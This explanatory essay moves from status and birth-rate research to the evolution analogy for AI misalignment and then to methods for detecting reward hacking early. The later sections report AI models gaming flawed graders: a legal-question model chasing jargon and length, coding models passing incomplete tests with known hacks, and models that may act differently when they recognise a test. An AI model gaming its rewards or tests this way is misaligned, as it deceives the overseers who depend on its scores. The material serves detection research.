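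This link is weak. If status and reproduction both follow bell curves, a man in the top half for status has a 56 per cent chance of being in the top half for reproduction, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. Over many generations, natural selection could still favour a desire for status, provided that the desire is partly heritable and that status itself leads to more children. The correlation does not establish that status has this effect, because good health, for example, might lead to both higher status and more children.

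Von Rueden and Jaeggi give the correlation between male rank and mating success in other primates as 0.80, on a stretched scale that statisticians use for averaging correlations. This converts to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. The gap between people and other primates is therefore smaller than the paper's summary suggests, but still large.

Foragers often make decisions by consensus and have few possessions, so status might have been expected to matter less among them than among farmers. It didn't. The average was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who grow crops in garden plots, 0.18 for farmers with ploughs and draught animals, and 0.29 for herders. The figure for herders rests on only 15 results, and the differences are not statistically significant. The kind of status made no clear difference either. Marriage customs mattered more:

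| Measure of reproductive success | Some men have several wives | Monogamy |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Lower child mortality | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Younger, healthier or more productive wife | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Status was linked much more closely to mating and births than to keeping children alive, so it could lose much of its reproductive value if having partners and sex stopped leading to births.

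### Wealth, education and the fall in birth rates

The *demographic transition* is the change from high birth and death rates to low ones. Hackman and Hruschka (2020) note in *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* that during this transition, wealthier families reduce their fertility earlier and by more than everyone else.

This difference in timing could by itself produce the negative link that Skirbekk reported. Suppose richer families have six children and poorer ones have five. Richer families then drop to two, and poorer ones do the same 40 years later. The link is negative for those 40 years and disappears afterwards. A negative link during the transition is therefore poor evidence of a permanent one.

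How status is measured also matters. A television or a car shows that a household has money, but also that it takes part in an economy where schooling leads to paid jobs. Hackman and Hruschka separated the two using surveys of 562,324 women. They assumed that land, livestock and consumer goods reflect what a household can afford, which they call *economic capacity*, while consumer goods and education reflect access to *market opportunities*. Women in households with more market opportunities consistently had fewer children. Those in households with greater economic capacity generally had more, although this effect was weaker.

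An invented example shows how richer families can have fewer children overall but more within every group:

| Family | Children, poorer | Children, richer |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| In town | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| All, if 20 per cent of poorer and 80 per cent of richer families live in town | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Hackman and Hruschka cite a real example from Mongolia, where wealth and family size were negatively related across urban and rural groups but positively related within each group.

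Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2015), in *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality*, found a similar split in 22 rural Polish communities, where many households combined farming with paid work. They analysed data from 1,972 women, who had 3.8 children on average by the end of their childbearing years. The table gives the change in number of children for an increase of one standard deviation in each measure, with the others held constant:

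| Measure | Average change | Range across communities |
|---|---|---|
| Education, including parents' education and work | 7 per cent fewer | 20 per cent fewer to 13 per cent more |
| Household's involvement in paid work | 5 per cent fewer | 8 to 2 per cent fewer |
| Wealth outside farming | 3 per cent more | 5 per cent fewer to 11 per cent more |
| Farm wealth | 5 per cent more | 1 to 8 per cent more |

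After accounting for differences between communities, wealth outside farming had no clear average effect on how many children women had. More of this wealth tended to go with more children among less educated women and fewer among the most educated.

Both studies are about women, whereas von Rueden and Jaeggi studied men. Comparing the three shows that status relates to family size differently in different settings, but it doesn't show that one relationship reversed. Showing a reversal would require the same measure for the same sex before and after birth rates fell.

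### Men in industrial societies

Studies conflict on whether wealthier men in rich countries have more children. Hackman and Hruschka cite studies in which wealthier, higher-status men in Western countries have fewer. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite several studies in which wealthier men in industrial societies have modestly more, mainly because poorer men are more likely to be childless.

Childlessness may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose 10 per cent of richer men have no children and the rest have 2.0 on average, while 25 per cent of poorer men have none and the rest have 2.2. Poorer fathers then have more children on average than richer fathers, but when childless men are counted, richer men average 1.80 children and poorer men 1.65. A study's result can therefore depend on whether it includes men without children.

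In *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II*, Stulp, Sear and colleagues (2016) point to two studies that reached opposite conclusions partly because they analysed different people. In the survey Stulp and colleagues used, of Americans born between 1957 and 1964, women reported 7 per cent more surviving children than men, probably because men under-report children from earlier relationships and previously married men are more likely to be missing from the survey. If poorer men under-report more than richer ones, wealth will look more favourable to reproduction than it is. Income and *net worth* (what people own minus what they owe) can also have different effects, and most studies measure only income.

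Stulp and colleagues also found that family sizes had become very similar. Among white Americans, there were about twice as many two-child families as there would be if everyone had children at random at the same average rate. When most people have two or three children, wealth cannot make as much difference to family size as it does where some men have no children and others have ten.

A positive link between status and number of children among men today may have survived the fall in birth rates or returned afterwards. To tell which, researchers would need to compare successive generations in the same country. Abdellaoui, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, think that selection on traits linked to status may have changed direction over time, and that its effects may not be linear. There are good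 reasons not to assume that the link reversed permanently, but the evidence that it is now becoming positive again is weak.

### Fewer children but more descendants?

A small family could still be a good reproductive strategy if the children did so well that they had large families themselves. If a couple had two children instead of four, each child would need to have twice as many children to produce the same number of grandchildren. Hackman and Hruschka cite studies showing that, in populations with low birth rates, gaining wealth and status at the expense of family size did not lead to more descendants in the long run.

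This is stronger evidence of a failed proxy than a low birth rate alone, and it addresses the objection that counting children is too short-term a measure of reproductive success. But it concerns families that had fewer children in exchange for status, so it doesn't contradict the finding that some richer men have more children. For those men, status and reproduction may still be linked, if only weakly.

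### Why the link weakened

Contraception is the simplest explanation. In von Rueden and Jaeggi's data, status was linked to reproduction mainly through mating and births, and contraception allows people to have sex without having children. A high-status man could still attract more partners without fathering more children, and people's desires would not have had to change. Richer families may have had access to contraception first, which would explain why they shrank first, but access doesn't explain why they wanted fewer children.

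A second explanation is that preparing a child for adult life came to take more time and money. Suppose a couple can spend 12 units of time and money on raising children. In a farming economy, spending more than two units on a child adds little to its prospects, so the couple can raise six children well. When jobs reward schooling, spending up to six units on each child keeps improving its prospects, so the couple has two children.

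Hackman and Hruschka describe a version of this theory by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues. Parents cannot see how many grandchildren they will have, so they pay attention to their children's skills and later success. On this account, these are proxies that used to reliably predict the number of grandchildren. They no longer do in modern societies, but parents continue to invest in them.

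The results from 64 countries fit this theory, because women whose households had more market opportunities had fewer children. However, Hackman and Hruschka inferred those opportunities partly from education. The results would fit whether education reduced family size by raising the return on investing in children, by giving women better-paid work, or by exposing them to different ideas about family life.

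In Poland, Colleran and colleagues found no evidence that the most educated women became wealthier by having fewer children. This counts against the idea that these women improved their own position by having small families, although their children might have benefited instead. The researchers also found that more educated women did not start having children later.

A third explanation is competition for status. Status is relative, so when one family spends more on education or housing, others have to spend more to keep their position. If every family does this, their ranks stay the same but they have less left for raising children. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that this could also happen in nonindustrial societies where children's prospects depend heavily on inherited wealth, because dividing an estate among many heirs leaves each with less. The very richest may avoid the problem, since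 they can afford both status and a large family. This might explain why genetic studies find that a few men left very many descendants after farming began, even though status is no more strongly linked to reproduction among farmers than among foragers.

Competition for status is hard to separate from investment in children. Hackman and Hruschka treat a child's education and success as forms of status, so paying for a good school counts as both. The two differ in motive. Parents who care only about how well their children live would be satisfied if all children did equally well, whereas parents who care about rank would not. Data on wealth, education and number of children cannot distinguish these motives.

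Of the three explanations, the rising cost of preparing children for paid work has the best support, and contraception lets parents act on it. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because preferences can also spread between people whose circumstances differ. In earlier work on the same Polish communities, Colleran and colleagues found that once enough women in a community were educated, less educated women also came to want small families. The strong preference for two children in the United States likewise suggests a shared norm, which people can follow whether or not a small family improves their own children's prospects.

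## What evolution's record shows about training AI

Some AI researchers see human evolution as a warning about training AI. The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who each made it in a 2022 essay. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes both essays at length. Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their 2025 book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they use evolution to challenge the intuition that developers will get friendly AIs if they keep selecting for friendly responses.

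Natural selection favoured whatever raised *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts an individual's own offspring plus the extra offspring that relatives have because of its help. It produced people who want food and sex, among other things, but hardly anyone who wants fitness itself. For most of human history these wants led to children anyway, but then people became capable enough to invent modern contraception, which lets them have sex without having children. By analogy, developers could train an AI on exactly the right measure and still get one that wants something else. The difference might show only once the AI had become very capable.

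Yudkowsky also explains why a learner's skills might carry over to new situations when its goals don't. A wrong belief leads to failed predictions, which can reveal the mistake in any situation, but a goal that fitted the training and differs from the intended one causes no failed predictions, so nothing corrects it. Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", where *alignment* means the match between an AI's goals and what people want. Soares uses the term *sharp left turn* for the point when an AI's capabilities carry over to new situations but its alignment doesn't.

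Evolution is clear evidence that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. Even the critique *The evolution argument sucks* (2026) accepts this. Critics mostly dispute the stronger claim that evolution shows what will probably happen when developers train a powerful AI.

### Was fitness ever the goal?

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) denies that evolution tried and failed to instil fitness. Suppose a breeder who likes light-coloured moths starts with 36 light ones, 48 in-between ones and 16 dark ones. The breeder lets all the light moths, three-quarters of the in-between ones and half of the dark ones breed, which raises the light gene's share from 60 to 67.5 per cent. If each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies, each original copy of the light gene leaves 45 copies on average, and each original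 copy of the dark gene leaves 32.5. The breeder's goal was light colour, and these figures, which are the two genes' fitness, measure how strongly the breeding favoured it.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this reading, arguing that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each of four major definitions.

The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Dark moths did better in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones did better again when the air cleared. Some bacteria make a poison and its antidote, which gives them an advantage until all their surviving neighbours are immune. Making the poison then wastes energy, and eventually so does making the antidote. Once no bacteria are protected, the poison becomes useful again. Sotala concludes that selection never had one constant target for people to deviate from.

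Sotala also doubts that contraception marked a break with the past. People limited family size long before it, including by infanticide and neglect, and foragers had smaller families than farmers. On this view, selection gave people several desires, including sex, having children and caring for them, and people still weigh these desires according to their circumstances. An AI trained only to care about human values should keep its goal even more reliably, because its training would not have given it competing desires.

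Byrnes answers with a story about a designer who does have a goal. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them the ability to learn, a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar, and checks that they do well in Africa. When she returns today, humans still have all the drives she gave them, as Sotala says. But they also take drugs to suppress their appetite, use hormonal birth control and explore imaginary worlds in video games. Ev would hardly have foreseen any of this, even though she designed the drives.

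Sotala's point is a good correction to talk of evolution "failing", but it doesn't remove the problem. Drives that once raised reproductive success can stop doing so whether or not anyone intended the connection. Changing conditions don't rule out a constant standard either. A chess program that learns by playing against itself needs new tactics as its opponent improves, but its reward is always for winning. The contrast between evolution and training with a constant goal also suits an image classifier better than a language model, whose training objective changes from stage to stage.

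### Do human numbers count as success?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, judges evolution by its results. Humans are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence usually broke the link between desires and reproduction, Cannell would expect to find the ruins of other clever species that had stopped reproducing. Nobody has found any, though Cannell accepts that only a surviving lineage could make this observation. On this view, people who don't want children don't change the verdict, because the species as a whole has done extremely well.

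A commenter on Cannell's essay objects that selection favours genes whose share of the population grows, rather than large populations, and that the two can conflict. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but once everyone has it, crowding cuts everyone's offspring by 20 per cent. The gene spreads to the whole population, which then has 12 per cent fewer offspring than before. The test is then whether people do what would most increase their own genes' share, and they plainly don't. Byrnes points out that if they did, men would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors.

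Cannell replies that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks evolution has already ended in disaster, but doing well on a measure so far doesn't show that people are pursuing what it measures. For an AI, the difference between doing well on a measure and pursuing what it measures matters most when the AI's options change.

Byrnes argues that people's options are still changing, largely because people keep inventing new ones. If future medicine replaced DNA with a more durable molecule, or people copied their minds onto computers and gave up their bodies, Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on whether she cared about DNA itself or about descendants of any kind. Either goal would have led her to design the same people, so their success up to now doesn't show which goal they would satisfy later. Birth rates are already below replacement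 in most countries, which makes past success a doubtful guide to the future.

*The evolution argument sucks* suggests that there might be fewer people today if humans had wanted children more. The desires that distract people from having children may also have led them to build industrial civilisation, which greatly increased the population. This is possible, but nobody can rerun history to check, and the essay's author concedes in the comments that it is the most speculative part of the case.

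### Is selection anything like training?

Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*. A program calculates how a small change in each of the network's internal numbers would affect its score, adjusts all the numbers in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many times. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that natural selection is too different from gradient descent for us to learn anything about AI from evolution's results.

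Selection acts on people's values only indirectly. It changes genes, which shape how a brain learns and what it finds pleasant or painful, and each brain then learns its own values from experience. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the AI directly.

Pope adds that people today grew up in the modern world and learned their values from the rewards they found there, so they are not ancient people moved to a new environment. Pope therefore treats ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs, which naturally gave different results. Pope's argument is right about learned values. But inborn tastes, such as the liking for sugar, already existed when the environment changed, so part of what selection produced did meet new conditions.

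Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that a case can still be evidence after someone has explained it, since otherwise we would have to throw out almost every historical comparison. Pope replies that the causes have to match as well as the outcomes. If a carmaker's vehicles explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, other carmakers learn nothing about whether their own vehicles will explode.

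The experiments with game-playing agents are a better test of this objection. Gradient descent adjusted those networks directly and often, yet one learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. So a learner can acquire the wrong goal without indirect selection, though indirectness may make the gap between the learned and intended goals larger or harder to correct.

In an earlier essay, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope recommends comparing AI training with what a person learns in a lifetime. There are billions of people to study, and their values have much in common with what they have found rewarding. A person who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to wipe them out after becoming very powerful. But Pope acknowledges that people don't simply pursue reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure if it also killed a family member.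 This comparison is more encouraging than the one with evolution, but in both cases the learner ends up wanting something other than the training signal.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training, and proposes a different analogy. An imagined designer, Ev, writes people's reward and learning method, as programmers do for an AI, and people then learn within their lifetimes, as an AI does in training. But Ev left people alone for 100,000 years, while developers can watch an AI much more closely. Byrnes considers this difference important, but doubts that people could keep up with an AI that constantly discovered new options for itself.

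They also disagree about how unusual the human case was. Pope attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture. If even one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reaches the next, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI development has no similar store of lost learning to recover, so Pope expects no jump of that kind. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's account of evolutionary history. Byrnes objects that passing on ideas is only part of the process. People also judge which ideas make sense and build on those, and an AI that could do the same might go far beyond what people know.

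Pope's remaining argument is about what the learner can understand. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not differ in how much they valued it, and selection cannot favour a trait that doesn't vary. Yudkowsky had noted in *Thou Art Godshatter* that people only recently became able to think about fitness at all. A language model's training data, by contrast, includes a great deal about what people want. Cannell thinks people did have a rough version of the concept of fitness, citing old noble families who cared about their bloodlines. But even those families could not know how many descendants they would have, so experience could hardly teach them which choices increased the number.

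### Do people want status itself?

Selection may be able to instil more than simple desires, such as a taste for sugar. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre argues that many people pursue status as an abstract goal. The signs of status range from money to military success to technical skill, yet people recognise them and plan for decades to acquire them. People also seek prestige on internet forums where nobody sees anyone's face. This matters because if selection could instil only simple desires, its failure to instil a desire for fitness would be weak evidence about AI training.

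Tyre contrasts this with sexual attraction. Men may be attracted to features that once correlated with fertility, and learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to them. If status worked the same way, people would want a fixed set of sights and sounds, and would lose interest in status that came without them.

Tyre first presented this as good news about AI, because the desire for status had survived an enormous change of environment. After much criticism, Tyre called the post badly written and made a narrower claim. In the narrower version, evolution did fail to make people pursue fitness, and the desire for status doesn't show that aligning AI is easy. It is evidence only against one explanation of the failure, that selection cannot instil any goal more abstract than a response to what people see, hear or feel.

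In a reply to Tyre, Byrnes proposes that people have an inborn reward for approval, which responds mainly when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, has good or bad feelings about them. The reward begins with face-to-face meetings, and learning then extends it to similar situations, including online conversations. Byrnes thinks this works because the brain uses some of the same concepts for "I am happy" and "you are happy". Fitness has no such overlap, so the same mechanism could not have made people want fitness.

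Both accounts predict that people will seek prestige on forums, so Tyre's example can't decide between them. In everyday life, being admired and having high status usually go together. The accounts differ in less familiar situations:

| Situation | Someone who wants status | Someone who wants to feel liked or admired |
|---|---|---|
| Good work earns both rank and affection | Works hard | Works hard |
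| A chatbot gives constant praise that nobody else hears | Gains nothing from it | May find it very rewarding |
| A promotion would make its holder widely disliked | Accepts it | May refuse it |

The second situation is no longer hypothetical. Byrnes worries that people could become addicted to flattering digital friends, and cites Character.ai's claim that its chatbots were answering 20,000 queries a second. Heavy use alone doesn't show that people are using chatbots as a substitute for status, since many may find them entertaining. A better test would be whether people who receive more private praise from a chatbot put less effort into earning other people's respect.

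Even that test would require a definition of status that doesn't depend on what people seek. Tyre and Byrnes both raise the possibility that we call something "status" because people turned out to want it. One reviewer of Tyre's post notes that grooming marks status in some primates, but that learning this did not make the reviewer want to be groomed. Researchers could instead define status by something they can measure separately, such as how often others defer to a person.

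If Tyre is right, selection produced a durable, abstract goal that people kept pursuing after its link with having children had weakened. Similarly, an AI could learn the wrong goal, such as seeking approval, and that goal could generalise well, so that the AI pursued it skilfully in every new situation.

### What experiments on trained models could settle

*The evolution argument sucks* compares the appeal to evolution with predicting a particular war's casualties from the average of all past wars. The average hardly matters once there is direct evidence about the war itself, and researchers now have direct evidence about trained models. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* makes a similar argument, that developers constantly train networks for very specific tasks. But a network that succeeds at its task may still have learned a proxy, so the useful experiments include situations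 where pursuing the proxy and pursuing the target would lead to different behavior.

Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about what corresponds to the training signal in the human case. Yudkowsky compares it to genetic fitness, while Pope prefers to compare it to the pleasure and pain that a person feels. No experiment can show which comparison is proper, but one could test whether the choice matters. Researchers could train one group of agents directly on a score. For a second group, an outer program would select inborn rewards according to the score, and each new agent would learn from those rewards alone. If the second group pursued the wrong goal far more often in new situations, Pope would be right that the indirectness of selection explains much of the human case.

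Evolution and AI training also differ in how often something corrects the learner. Selection adjusts genes once a generation, whereas developers can correct a model many times a day. Researchers could change an agent's environment at a steady rate, vary the interval between corrections, and measure how far performance on the target falls between them. They would need to correct some agents with the true target and others with a flawed grader, because frequent correction by a flawed grader could strengthen the agents' pursuit of the proxy. The same experiment would help test Byrnes's doubt about supervision if the agents could make new tools and so change their own environment.

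The last question is whether it helps if the learner can represent the target. Researchers could train two similar models, only one of which has already learned the relevant concept, on a reward that fits the target and a proxy equally well. If Pope is right, the model that knows the concept should choose the target more often when the two later conflict. Existing results suggest that knowledge alone isn't enough, because some of the models that learned to answer "A" in mathematics tests still worked out the right number before choosing the wrong option. The experiment should also include a grader who is sometimes mistaken, to check whether the model has learned to predict the grader instead.

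## Methods that detect divergence early

Developers can correct a model many times a day, but only if they notice that the proxy has stopped tracking the target. Measuring the target is the surest way to notice, but it is usually slow or expensive, so researchers also look for warning signs that are easier to measure.

### Measuring the target on a sample

Suppose experts rate 50 answers at one point in training and another 50 later, and the true correlation between the proxy and their ratings has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. A standard statistical test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate detects this fall only about half the time, because 50 answers give an imprecise estimate of the correlation. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about 100 answers at each point. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Across 20 such tests on fresh samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64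 per cent if nothing has changed.

Random samples are even worse at finding rare errors. A sample of 50 cases has only a 5 per cent chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 cases. Hard selection concentrates such errors, which makes them easier to find. In the earlier scanner example, 43 per cent of the cases with a proxy value above 3 were faulty, so five cases drawn from that group would have a 94 per cent chance of including a faulty one. Labelling the highest-scoring outputs is therefore a much better use of experts' time than labelling typical ones. Developers could also select harder than they plan to in use, to find some errors before training reaches them.

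The correlation between a proxy and its target can fall while the target improves, and it may not fall when the target collapses, as Sahoo and Shenk (2026) found in *Better Call Reward*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose while accuracy fell from 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 7 per cent. The model had mostly stopped answering. The share of responses with a yes or no in the required format dropped from 90 to 11 per cent, perhaps because longer responses were cut off before the final line.

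After the run, Sahoo and Shenk calculated the correlation between reward and correctness over a moving window of training answers. It stayed near zero throughout, because answers that looked lawyerly were never much more likely to be correct. This method detects divergence as a drop in the correlation, so it can only work if the correlation starts high.

The researchers also tracked how far gains in the proxy exceeded gains in correctness, and this gap widened. But to put the two on the same scale, they assumed that both had moved together during the first tenth of training. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions had already fallen from 50 to 33 per cent by step 45 of 476, within that tenth. Testing the model on those questions every 15 steps gave a clearer warning. This was a single run of one model, so the timing could differ in other runs or models.

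Another measure scored how lawyerly each answer looked. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also encouraged, so training pushed the score close to its maximum and it stopped being informative. A check on a proxy should share as few features with that proxy as possible.

### Disagreement between reward models

Developers can train several reward models, average their scores, and treat disagreement as a sign that an answer needs checking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that such *ensembles* reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it, because all the members share some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

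Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors matter. If J reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ between them, averaging their scores is as good as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

models with independent errors. The table applies their results to a program that picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers. It assumes light-tailed errors with a variance of 1. Overstatement is the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true quality, and disagreement is the variance of the models' scores for the same answer.

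| Reward models | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent models | Upper limit on average overstatement | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 3.0 | none |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.09 |

The more correlated the ten models' errors are, the less the models disagree and the less averaging them helps. Adding more models hardly changes this. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of models is only as good as averaging two independent ones.

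Analysing an ensemble's scores cannot reveal an error that all its models share. Suppose three reward models score an answer 8, 8 and 9. Those scores fit an answer that deserves about 8, but they also fit one that deserves 3 and that all three models overrate by about 5. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a language model on an ensemble's judgements of its solutions to mathematics problems. The model's accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as had happened with a single evaluator.

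Detecting an error shared by every member of an ensemble requires a measure from outside it. If that measure is a single stronger judge, the judge's mistakes look the same as a shared error. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate judge. If the ensemble disagrees with both, the error is probably the ensemble's.

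### Unfamiliar inputs and predicted accuracy

A developer can also check whether the inputs still resemble the training data. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for doing this on images that lack the object of interest but share its spurious features, such as Waterbirds backgrounds without birds. It measured how often a method rated a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

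A common method that relies on the classifier's own confidence scored 62 per cent on the bird backgrounds. It scored 46 per cent, worse than guessing, on photographs of bald men shown to a classifier of hair colour. Measuring the distance to similar training images scored 99 per cent on the backgrounds but only 55 per cent on the bald men. Over five datasets, the confidence method averaged 62 per cent, the distance method 80 per cent, and the researchers' own method 85 per cent. In tests on the bird images, a stronger spurious correlation in the training data generally made detection worse.

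Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some situations where the proxy and target diverge. For example, a classifier can mislabel a water bird photographed on land, even though the bird and the background are each familiar. Classifiers also handle many unfamiliar images correctly, so some of the detector's alarms will be false.

Other methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new data without any labels. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten of them on 1,444 trained models and 29 sets of test data. For each set, they measured how well a method ranked the models by their true accuracy, with 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. These are the results for three of the methods, with the number out of all ten that scored above 0.7:

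| Test data | Agreement between models | Share of confident predictions | Mix of predicted labels | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificially degraded photographs | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 9 |
| Waterbirds | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.96 | 1 |
| Hair colour in portraits | 0.16 | 0.39 | −0.92 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.79 | 1 |

The last three sets involve strong spurious correlations and contain only the group on which models usually do worst, such as water birds on land. Most blond people in the portrait training data are women, so models confidently label blond men as not blond. Without labels, such mistakes look the same as confident correct answers.

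Another probable cause of the strongly negative scores is that every image in these tests had the same label. A method that compares the mix of predicted labels with the usual mix rates a model as unreliable if it gives every image the same label, so the best models were rated the least reliable.

To test whether spurious correlations were responsible, Yu and colleagues divided a different set of images by category, which creates groups with weaker correlations. The methods they tried worked fairly well on these groups, with average scores between 0.64 and 0.79. Because the images also differed, the comparison supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

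Some of these failures are unavoidable. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, prove that different changes can leave exactly the same trace in the inputs while having opposite effects on a proxy's usefulness. Here is a simplified version of their example. A blood test reading equals the severity of an illness plus measurement error, and both are normally distributed with variance 1. The reading therefore accounts for half of the variation in severity. Later, the variance of the readings rises from 2 to 5:

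| What changed | Variance of severity | Variance of error | Variance of readings | Variation in severity that the reading accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients differ more from one another | 4 | 1 | 5 | 80 per cent |
| The equipment is less precise | 1 | 4 | 5 | 20 per cent |

The reading has become a better proxy for severity in one case and a worse one in the other, but the readings have the same distribution in both. No method that uses only the readings can distinguish the two cases. Measuring the true severity of about 20 patients would nearly always show which case applies.

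When different changes leave different traces, a program can learn from past environments when to rely on a proxy. Zuo and Wang tried this on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., treating each day as an environment. Their program's average squared error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 when all the weather measurements were always used. A program can learn this only if the proxy failed in some of the past environments.

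### Signals inside the model

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for signs that a model had learned how its evaluator works before the model began to exploit it. They trained language models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known weaknesses. A complete set, which did not affect the reward, served as the target.

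At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model a fixed collection of programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. They asked whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded the replies. The warning score was the share of programs for which the model showed strong understanding on all three points. This is the order of events, averaged over runs:

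| Training step | What the researchers could measure |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model judges whether programs are correct |
| 47 | It predicts what the tests will accept |
| 103 | It explains how a wrong program can pass |
| 124 | The warning score passes 0.35 |
| 164 | At least a quarter of the model's own programs are hacks |

The warning score gave a lead of about 40 steps. It also provided information beyond the current rate of hacking. Among checkpoints where hacks made up less than 5 per cent of programs, the hacking rate 20 steps later averaged 5 per cent for those with a low warning score and 37 per cent for those with a high score.

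Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the runs it describes, though they report the same order of events for nearby values. The same threshold may not suit another model. A more capable model might do well on all three questions before training starts, and a model can understand a weakness without exploiting it. The method also needs examples of known hacks, so it may miss an exploit that nobody has thought of.

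The researchers found the same three abilities in the network's internal activity four to seven steps before they appeared in its replies. But they built the detectors from the model at step 200, after hacking had begun, so nobody could have used them for early warning during that run. The detectors would help in a later run only if the same internal patterns recurred.

The warning score also stays high after hacking nearly stops. When the researchers switched the reward to the complete tests at about step 180, hacking fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent, but the score stayed at about 0.73. This is a false alarm if the score is used to predict current behaviour. When the flawed reward returned, however, hacking was widespread again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score therefore seems to measure how ready a model is to hack, while the reward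 determines whether it does.

*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before training begins, the step at which half of a model's answers will be hacks. The forecast takes into account the rest of the training set-up as well as the starting model's behaviour, because a model that rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit and quickly come to depend on it. The forecast can also draw on earlier runs.

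### Tests that separate proxy from target

A developer who suspects a particular proxy can build distinguishing situations to test for it. The learner that got 98 of 100 training situations right by pursuing a proxy would fail every case in a test of ten distinguishing situations. Fifty situations drawn at random from its training would include at least one distinguishing situation only about 64 per cent of the time, and a single failure would look like noise. Moving the coin in CoinRun and shuffling the answers to multiple-choice questions were tests of this sort. Developers can run these tests before deployment and need few cases, but they have to guess the proxy first. The tests are also less reliable with a model that recognises them and behaves differently.

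Human feedback can reveal a proxy's errors without anyone having to guess them in advance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* first trains a policy on a human-written reward. People then compare this policy's behaviour with that of a *reference policy*, such as an imitation of ordinary drivers. In the traffic example, the trained policy blocks the slip road, while the reference policy lets cars merge. People prefer the reference policy even though the written reward scores it lower, which shows where the reward is wrong. A program learns a correction from such comparisons, adds it to the reward, trains a new policy and repeats.

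The method is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where people agree with it. Where they disagree, it mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour they rejected, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewarding something too highly. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic, glucose control and a simple grid world, the method matched or outperformed all the alternatives in the study by the end of training, and it needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Asking people instead about behaviour on which several learned rewards differed was generally less efficient.

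A program that knew the true reward made these comparisons, with some random errors added. People may overlook harm that such a program would take into account. Even with the repaired reward, much longer training eventually made results worse in the glucose simulation.

#### Rules for surrogate markers

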